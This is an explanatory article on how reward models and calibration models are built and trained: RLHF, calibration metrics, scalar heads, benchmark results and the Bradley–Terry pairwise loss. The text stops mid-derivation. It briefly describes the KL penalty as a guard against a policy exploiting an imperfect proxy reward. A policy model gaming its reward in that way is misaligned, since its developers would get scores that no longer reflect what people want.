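# Reward models and confidence-calibration models: architectures, ranking losses, objectives and costs

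## What each kind of model is for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people tend to prefer. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training procedure behind assistants such as ChatGPT. A confidence-calibration model, or calibration model, takes much the same input and estimates the probability that the response is correct. Engineers often build both from the same pretrained network with nearly the same added parts, but train them on different data to minimise different losses (measures of error), so their outputs mean different things.

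### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so it continues whatever text it gets. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no further training, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then added text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

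In 2022, OpenAI set out the standard way to get from the first behaviour to the second, with a model called InstructGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The developers keep the next-token objective but train the model on roughly 10,000 examples of a question followed by a good answer, most of them written by people. The model learns the question-and-answer format and some basic skills from these examples.

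Next, people compare responses. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair records only which response the labeller preferred. The method uses comparisons because few people could write a formula for a good explanation of a concept like opportunity cost, but most can read two explanations and pick the better one.

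The developers then train the reward model on these comparisons, which for InstructGPT covered 33,000 prompts. They usually start from the fine-tuned language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train the whole network to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. The usual loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. The reward model then replaces the labellers, who could not rate all the text that the last stage produces.

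That last stage is the reinforcement learning. The language model under training now goes by the name of policy. It writes responses to a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each response, and the learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

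Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ generates, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to give a certain response as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts about 0.3 from that response's reward.

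The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want (Lambert calls it a proxy objective). It was trained on a limited number of comparisons between responses, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like those.

### Where learned reward models stand in 2026

Developers now have two other sources of reward. One is a program that checks the answer. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short script extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs unit tests. The other source is a language model used as a judge, also called a generative reward model, which usually writes an assessment before giving a score or verdict. Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria for the specific prompt. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*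 (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training.

Some laboratories have gone further and given up the single-number reward model. According to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses programs to check answers that are easy to verify and has the policy network itself judge the rest, guided by a rubric. Nvidia still runs RLHF, but with judges. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter model to compare every pair of responses to a prompt, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) averages a judge's scores over several rubrics.

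Sources disagree on whether judges predict preferences better than scalar models, which output only a number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that judges are more accurate, while Lambert finds that they tend to score lower than existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The two claims may concern different judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an off-the-shelf language model reached 60.0% accuracy on a preference dataset, and a judge trained by reinforcement learning reached 83.2% on the same data. Accuracy therefore depends a good deal on whether the judge was trained for the task. According to Lambert's September 2026 edition, the scalar model trained on pairs is still the most common kind of reward model, and "reward model" on its own usually refers to this kind.

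### One question, two kinds of score

The question "When did the Suez Canal open?" might get two answers. Answer A is "It opened in November 1859, after a decade of digging under the French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps." Answer B is "1869." Only B is right, because 1859 is the year digging began.

A reward model might give A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 0.6 (the numbers in this example are invented). The gap is a prediction that most labellers would pick A, perhaps because they like a full sentence with some history and do not look up the date. The 1.4 means nothing on its own. If both answers had been wrong, or both right, the model would still have scored one above the other, because it was trained only to rank them.

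A calibration model takes one answer at a time. It might output 0.15 for A and 0.90 for B. Anyone can test these numbers by checking many answers that received 0.90, about nine in ten of which should be right. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model diagnosing a rare disease, which may attach 95% confidence to a wrong answer when its limited knowledge of the field justifies something nearer 40%. A doctor deciding whether to order another test needs the 40% figure, and would get little help from a score showing that patients would like this answer better than another.

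Labellers often prefer the correct answer, so a reward score carries some information about correctness, though how much has to be measured.

The names in the literature do not always follow this division. Lambert describes an "outcome reward model" as one that learns from single answers labelled right or wrong and predicts the probability that an answer is correct. This makes it effectively a calibration model, though its probabilities may not be accurate. Lambert classes a model trained with a ranking loss on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question as an ordinary reward model, even though correctness determines which answer ranks higher in each pair.

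### From text to a number

Both kinds of model are built on a backbone, which is a pretrained transformer network. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, which contains 4,096 numbers in the smaller version of *DeepSeek-V4*. Hidden states are useful because an operation called attention brings information from other tokens into each one.

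Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, divide pretrained models into those that encode a sequence as vectors for another system to use and those that generate text. The first group are mostly encoders, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in which every token attends to every other token. The second group are mostly decoders, the GPT-style design behind today's chat models, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Decoders need this restriction because they learn by predicting the next token, which would be pointless if they already had access to it.

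In the sentence "The bank of the river flooded", an encoder's hidden state for "bank" can reflect the word "river", so it can represent a riverbank rather than a financial institution. A decoder's hidden state for "bank" cannot reflect "river", because that word comes later. In a decoder, only the final token's hidden state can reflect the whole text, which affects where a reward model should read its score from.

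To get from a hidden state to a score, the model multiplies the vector by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. The sum can be any number, positive or negative. A calibration model then typically passes it through the sigmoid function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1: $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ and $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. The number that goes into the sigmoid is a logit. It equals the logarithm of the odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, for the probability $p$ that comes out. The sigmoid guarantees only that the output has the form of a probability. Anyone can apply it to a reward model's 1.4 and get 0.80, but nothing in that step connects the 0.80 to how often such answers are right.

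### How to tell whether the probabilities are any good

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. Xie and colleagues state this as a condition, which in ordinary notation is $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = v) = v$ for every value $v$. The table applies the idea to ten invented predictions, six of which were right.

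| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With each row of the table as one bin,

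$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.067 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.11.$$

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all ten predictions go into a single bin, the average stated probability is 0.67 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.07. Small bins are also noisy, because two answers provide very little evidence about whether 0.2 was the right probability.

A worse weakness of ECE is that a model can get a perfect score even if nobody could use it to decide which answers to trust. A second model that ignores its input and outputs 0.6 for every answer would have an ECE of exactly zero, better than the first model's 0.11, because six of the ten answers are right and its one bin has no gap. Yet it would give right and wrong answers the same number.

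The problem shows up in AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which gives 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The first model scores the right answer higher in 16 pairs and ties in six, so its AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. The constant model ties in all 24 and gets 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

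The Brier score penalizes both kinds of failure. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. At a stated probability of 0.9, a right answer contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and a wrong one contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.61 over ten answers, so the first model's Brier score is 0.161. This is better than the constant model's score of $(6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36)/10 = 0.24$.

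The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model states the true probability. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and $p = q$ makes it as small as it can be. Not every sensible-looking loss has this property. Take the plain absolute difference between probability and outcome, and let $q = 0.7$. Stating 0.7 costs 0.42 on average, while stating 1.0 costs only 0.30, so training on absolute error would push the model towards false certainty. The logarithmic loss, which charges $-\log p$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a wrong one, is proper like the Brier score.

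AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered. Halving every probability in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.79 but raises the ECE from 0.11 to about 0.31. Researchers can therefore compute AUROC on a reward model's raw scores as well as on a calibration model's probabilities, while ECE and the Brier score require numbers that are interpreted as probabilities of being right.

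## How a language model is turned into a reward model

A language model needs few additions to become a reward model. Suppose the reward model has to score the answer "1869." to the question "When did the Suez Canal open?" A program first joins the question and answer into one sequence in the format chat models use, with a marker before each turn and an end-of-sequence token after the answer. The tokenizer splits this sequence into perhaps 20 tokens, and the backbone computes a hidden state for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, a common backbone, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

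So far nothing differs from ordinary text generation. A language model would now multiply the final hidden state by its language-modelling head, a matrix with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each possible next token. In Llama 3.1 8B this matrix has 128,256 rows and about 525 million weights. A reward model has no next token to predict, so its developers remove the matrix and attach a scalar head, which has a single row of 4,096 weights and a constant:

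$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_T + b.$$

Here $h_T$ is the hidden state of the last token, $w$ is the row of weights and $b$ is the constant. The new weights usually start at random values, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. Lambert describes adding a small linear head like this as the most common way to build a reward model.

### Which token the score comes from

In a decoder, the head uses the hidden state of the last token because it is the only one that can reflect the whole text. The first token attends only to itself and is normally the same start marker every time, so using its hidden state would give every response the same score.

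An encoder has no such restriction, so the head could read any of its tokens. By convention it reads the first, a special classification token that BERT's tokenizer puts at the start of every input. That token doesn't stand for a word, so its hidden state can represent the whole text. Some developers instead average the hidden states of all the tokens, which is called mean pooling.

Reading the last token is easy to get wrong because the software scores responses in batches, and every sequence in a batch must have the same length. If one sequence has 20 tokens and another has 60, the software adds 40 padding tokens to the end of the shorter one. It also keeps a mask with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. Lambert's example code finds the last real token by adding up the mask and subtracting one, then reads the hidden state at that position. For the shorter sequence this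 is position 19, the twentieth token when counting from zero.

The calculation works only if the padding comes after the text. Text-generation software often puts the padding first, so that new tokens directly follow the prompt. The 20 real tokens then occupy positions 40 to 59, and position 19 holds padding. Another bug can occur when a tokenizer has no padding token and developers reuse the end-of-sequence token as padding, as they often do. Code that finds the end of the text by skipping padding will then skip the real end token too. Both bugs can occur without an error message, and the model still returns a score that looks normal.

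A response can also lack an end token, usually because the software cut it off at a maximum length. The head then scores the response from a position it was not trained on. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested standard reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters at different positions. They ranked 84% to 94% of pairs correctly from their scores at the end of each response, but only 48% to 60% from their scores halfway through, which is close to chance. The information missing from half a response explains only part of the drop, because a model that Nikulkov trained to score partial responses reached 88.9%. A missing end token is a milder case, since standard models' scores become meaningful only near the end of a response. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoided most truncation by allowing sequences of about 16,000 tokens.

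### Why developers start from a fine-tuned model

Developers usually attach the scalar head to a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, though they could use one straight out of pretraining. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting model matters. They trained 40 chat models as reward models on the same small preference dataset and also compared several checkpoints descended from Llama 3.1 8B.

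The results were scored on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the preferred response the higher score, so random guessing gets about 50% of pairs right. The overall score is the average of the scores in four categories.

| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
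|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after preference training | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the overall score by more than 11 points, and most of the gain came in hard chat and safety. Ahrabian and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning data contain many examples of difficult conversations and of requests that a model should refuse. Accuracy on the easy chat pairs hardly changed, since even the raw model got almost 94% of them right.

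The later stages of Tülu's training lowered the score again. It is unclear how general this is, because Tülu is the only family that could be tested at every stage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, came within a point of the best checkpoint. Liu and colleagues started from finished chat models for their Llama-based reward models.

Starting the reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy can also make RLHF more effective. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran RLHF on a single policy, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, with 17 different reward models. Those that started from a Llama Instruct model often improved the policy little, even when they had high benchmark scores. The trained policies were much better when the reward model came from the same line of checkpoints as the policy.

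According to Lambert, developers usually train a reward model on the preference data only once, to keep it from memorising the data. Experiments by Malik and colleagues cast doubt on this practice, since eight of their 18 best models were trained on the data twice.

### The early encoders and decoders

One of the first reward models for text, published by Böhm and colleagues in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), used BERT to score summaries of news articles. Researchers had been training summarisers to maximise ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Böhm and colleagues instead learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries. Their model took only the article and the summary as input, so it needed no reference summary. They evaluated it by how well its scores correlated with the ratings, which makes its accuracy hard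 to compare with that of later models.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant, later released a reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with about 400 million parameters. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) lists its RewardBench results as 82.8% on chat, 73.4% on safety and 38.5% on reasoning. Guessing would give about 50% on reasoning, so something about the wrong solutions must have led the model to score them higher.

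PairRM, which Jiang, Ren and Lin introduced in 2023 as part of *LLM-Blender*, also uses a DeBERTa encoder of about 400 million parameters, but it takes the prompt and both responses as one input. Attention can then link a date in one response directly to a conflicting date in the other, whereas a scalar reward model reduces each response to a number before comparing them. However, PairRM's output describes a pair and gives little information about either response alone. Ranking 16 responses by comparing every pair takes 120 runs, or 240 if each pair is run in both orders, while a scalar model needs 16. The pairwise results can also be inconsistent, with A ranked above B, B above C and C above A.

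OpenAI used decoders from the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) put a randomly initialised linear head on the final hidden state of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, and this is still the standard design.

Stiennon and colleagues scaled this method up in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). They fine-tuned a model to summarise Reddit posts, then started from it to train reward models on about 65,000 human comparisons. On news articles, which the comparisons did not include, their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and their 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%. Labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger model was close to the practical limit. In a separate test on the Reddit data, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while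 doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

Despite that result, OpenAI paired InstructGPT's largest policy, which had 175 billion parameters, with a reward model of 6 billion. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) explained in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and it needed far more computing power. Stability mattered because the reward model was also the starting point for the value function, a network that predicts the final reward during reinforcement learning. In cross-validation, their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose comparisons were in the training data, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers.

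### Larger decoders and harder tests

By the end of 2024, decoder models led the RewardBench leaderboard. Ahrabian and colleagues found that Llama 3 models made up half of the top 30 entries. Scores on the benchmark had climbed above 90%, but Liu and colleagues found that going from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably improve results on seven newer tests.

RewardBench 2 is a harder replacement for RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones. The reward model has to score the good one highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time on these prompts. The prompts cover six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

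The ties category contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" would push a policy towards always answering "red".

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. RewardBench 2 scores also correlated strongly with accuracy in one practical use, picking the best of several responses. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick from 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks, the correlation was 0.87 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

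Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight reward models from the Chinese company Skywork, did best in their ranking. Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary scalar design and pairwise loss and concentrated on the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources. Human annotators checked some pairs with search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each round, the team trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong and searched for similar ones. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. Language models and reward models then filtered the remaining millions without further human checking, which left 26 million pairs for training.

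The table shows seven of the eight models, with two older ones for comparison. The average covers seven benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench.

| Model | Backbone | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
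| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM (2024) | Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 |

The eighth model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 88.6. Its training data included pairs that the filters had discarded, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The swap was meant to correct wrong labels, and the gain suggests that many of these pairs had been mislabeled.

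On average, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But on RewardBench 2, the smallest model scored only 34.0 on ties, compared with 81.2 for the main 8-billion-parameter model, and it trailed the 70-billion-parameter model by 15 points overall. Most of that benchmark's prompts were new, so the 15-point deficit deserves more weight than the average result.

### The return of small encoders

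Most work on encoder reward models stopped when decoders became standard, but a newer encoder, ModernBERT, has revived some interest. Pan used both of its versions, with 150 and 400 million parameters, to build reward models small enough to run many times per question.

Pan turned ModernBERT into a reward model by posing the comparison as a fill-in-the-blank question. The input contains an instruction, two responses numbered 0 and 1, and a final sentence saying that the better option is choice number blank. ModernBERT learned to fill in hidden words in pretraining, so its existing language-modelling head can fill in the number, and no scalar head is necessary. Pan had first tried the more obvious approach of adding a classification head, using either the first token or mean pooling, but the results were disappointing. Labelling every token of a response as good or bad was no better.

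Fill-in-the-blank gave an encoder little advantage over a classification head on ordinary text classification. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, compared the two approaches on a set of tasks, and ModernBERT averaged 84.7 with the blank and 84.4 with the head. Pan did not test each ingredient of the method separately, so the reason for the larger difference in reward modelling remains unclear.

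| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, one model per category | 400M | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| ModernBERT-large, one model for all | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| ModernBERT-base, one model per category | 150M | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

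The top row, where a 400-million-parameter encoder beats a 70-billion-parameter decoder on reasoning, combines three separate models, each trained for one category. A user would have to know which one to apply. The single model for all categories did much worse. Pan also averaged the weights of the three specialists, but the resulting model did not perform well across all categories.

Pan points out that the comparison is also uneven because these encoders process both responses together, while scalar models on the official benchmark score each response alone. Pan also merges the two chat categories, so the overall score is a mean of three numbers instead of the four RewardBench uses. This alone can change a result by a couple of points. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model used as a judge, scores 86.4 in Pan's table and 84.2 in Liu and colleagues' table.

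### Does the type of backbone matter?

We have decent evidence of how much each factor contributes in decoders. Size is the easiest to isolate because Liu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same data. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the average score by 8.4 points.

The effect of data is at least as large. Skywork's 2024 and 2025 models on Llama 3.1 8B have the same architecture and size, but the first was trained on about 80,000 pairs and the second on 26 million, and their average scores differ by almost 17 points. Quantity alone does not explain the difference, because the score barely changed when Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered pairs to their initial data. In an early version of the project, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best open 70-billion-parameter model.

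The choice of decoder family also makes a surprising difference. With the same data and nearly the same size, Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 8B by 6.5 points. A reward model built on Gemma 3 1B averaged 76.3, slightly higher than the 75.4 of one built on Qwen2.5 7B. But the ranking of families depends on the data and the test. Ahrabian and colleagues found that the best Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models beat Llama models of similar size by up to 14% in relative terms. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B beat Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probably because Qwen's chat models are strong at mathematics.

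None of this isolates the effect of using an encoder rather than a decoder. Pan's encoders differ from Skywork's decoders in size, preference data, pretraining, input format and scoring, and any of these could explain the gap. Decoders have also usually had extensive training on conversations, which encoders lack. This seems to explain some of the encoders' weakness in chat. When Pan trained ModernBERT on OpenAssistant conversations first, its chat accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.9%.

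*Seq vs Seq* (2025) describes paired encoders and decoders with the same architecture, pretraining data and training recipe, so a fair comparison of the two as reward models is now possible. Someone could train an equal-sized pair on the same preferences, each with a scalar head, and have each model score one response at a time. Any remaining difference would come from the direction of attention and the pretraining objective that goes with it.

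Until someone runs that experiment, the dominance of decoders is weak evidence that they make better reward models, because they have other advantages. The strongest and largest pretrained models are decoders, and a reward model that starts from the same checkpoint as the policy also shares its tokenizer. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer in their RLHF experiments because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement.

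### Scoring every token

A decoder has one clear advantage over an encoder, which is that the head can be applied to any token and the score depends only on the text up to that point. An encoder cannot do this in a single run, because its hidden state for the tenth token already reflects the rest of the response. Standard reward models don't use this advantage. Their training uses only the score at the end, and the halfway scores in Nikulkov's experiment show how this affects the scores at earlier tokens.

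Nikulkov's remedy is temporally coherent reward modelling. It trains the score at each token to equal the average final score of responses that begin the same way. Write $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the score at the last token. The method adds two penalties for each response to the usual pairwise loss:

$$a\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2 \;+\; b\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1}-\mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

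The first penalty pulls every earlier score towards the final one. The second pulls each score towards the next, which keeps the scores from jumping at words that add nothing. The constants $a$ and $b$ weight the two penalties. The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, makes training treat the bracketed score as a fixed target. Without it, the model could reduce the first penalty by moving its final scores towards the earlier ones.

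The early scores are averages of the final scores because the loss is squared error. Suppose that half of the responses with a certain opening end with a score of 2 and half with a score of 0. An early score of 2 would be right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, for a mean squared error of 2. An early score of 1 would always be off by 1, for a mean squared error of 1, which is the lowest possible.

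Nikulkov trained models with and without the penalties on the same data and tested them on held-out pairs. The table gives the percentage of those pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Backbone | End, standard | End, coherent | Halfway, standard | Halfway, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
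| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |

The extra information hardly changed accuracy at the end, which is the usual task. The halfway scores improved in every case, but the gain was small for Qwen3 1.7B, and Llama did much better than a Qwen3 model of the same size.

In one example, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where the 8 should be. The coherent model's score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed, while the standard model's scores fluctuated throughout. This suggests that the coherent model's token scores could help find errors, and Nikulkov tested this on ProcessBench, a benchmark of worked mathematical solutions. A coherent model on Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on whether final answers were right, scored 44.9 out of 100, slightly ahead of the best comparable method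 at 43.2. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on data with labels for individual steps scored 78.3. The difference in size accounts for some of the gap, but the token scores are a poor substitute for step labels where they exist.

A low score halfway through a response means that responses with this opening tend to end badly, which can happen even when nothing written so far is wrong. The average outcome also depends on which policy finishes the response, since a strong policy may often produce a good response from an opening where a weak one would fail. Nikulkov found that the scores only approximate these averages, although the errors shrink as the response gets longer.

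### Generative reward models

A generative reward model, or judge, keeps its language-modelling head, so it needs no conversion. It is instructed to evaluate one or more responses, and a program extracts the rating or choice from the text it writes. Pan's fill-in-the-blank encoder is similar to a judge that can write only one word. The format of the instruction affects the result, so Malik and colleagues tested each judge by asking for the best of four responses and, separately, for a rating of each response, and reported whichever format worked better.

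Results on RewardBench 2 help explain why sources disagree about whether judges are more accurate than scalar models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model used as a judge, scored 89.8 on the mathematics questions, while Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 77.6. A judge can work through a calculation before it gives a verdict, but a scalar model has to produce its number in a single pass. The Skywork model was better at recognising responses that had drifted off topic, scoring 98.4 to Gemini's 80.5.

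Liu and colleagues found a similar split when they combined all the language models that had labelled their data into one judge. It beat their best scalar model on two benchmarks of objective correctness (89.6 to 87.2 and 87.8 to 83.4) but lost on the other five, most of which involve more subjective preferences. They had trained the scalar model partly on those language models' labels. Much of its lead on the subjective tests probably comes from the human-checked pairs that guided the labelling, since in an earlier experiment filtering by language models alone had added only 0.1 points to the average score.

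## How the pairwise ranking loss works

Most of the scalar reward models described so far learned from pairs of responses with the same short loss function. Write $r_w$ for the score of the response that the labeller preferred and $r_l$ for the score of the one they rejected. The loss for that pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

The pairwise ranking loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected response scores further above the preferred one. The formula follows from a model of contests that statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

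### From preferences to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A team of strength 3 therefore beats a team of strength 1 in three matches out of four. A network's scores can be negative, so reward modelling sets $p_i = e^{r_i}$, which is positive for any score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives the sigmoid function:

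$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

In the Suez Canal example, answer A scored 0.8 higher than answer B. Since $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, the model predicts that 69% of labellers would choose A.

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit such a model. It looks for the network parameters that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Dividing by the number of pairs $n$ gives

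$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_w^{(k)} - r_l^{(k)}\big),$$

which is the average of the loss above.

Lambert points out that the logarithm must be taken before averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. Suppose a dataset has two pairs. One model gives the labellers' choices probabilities of 0.99 and 0.11, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The first model has the higher average (0.55 against 0.50) but gives the two choices a lower joint probability (0.11 against 0.25).

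This is logistic regression on score differences. Because the scalar head computes $w^\top h + b$, subtracting one score from the other gives

$$r_w - r_l = w^\top (h_w - h_l).$$

The right-hand side is the linear predictor of a logistic regression whose input is the difference between two sets of features. The constant $b$ cancels, so the pairwise loss doesn't determine its value. The main difference from textbook logistic regression is that the features change during training, because the backbone that produces the hidden states is also trained.

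### Easy, hard and mislabelled pairs

Training changes the network in proportion to the gradient of the loss. With $\Delta = r_w - r_l$, the gradient with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - 1.$$

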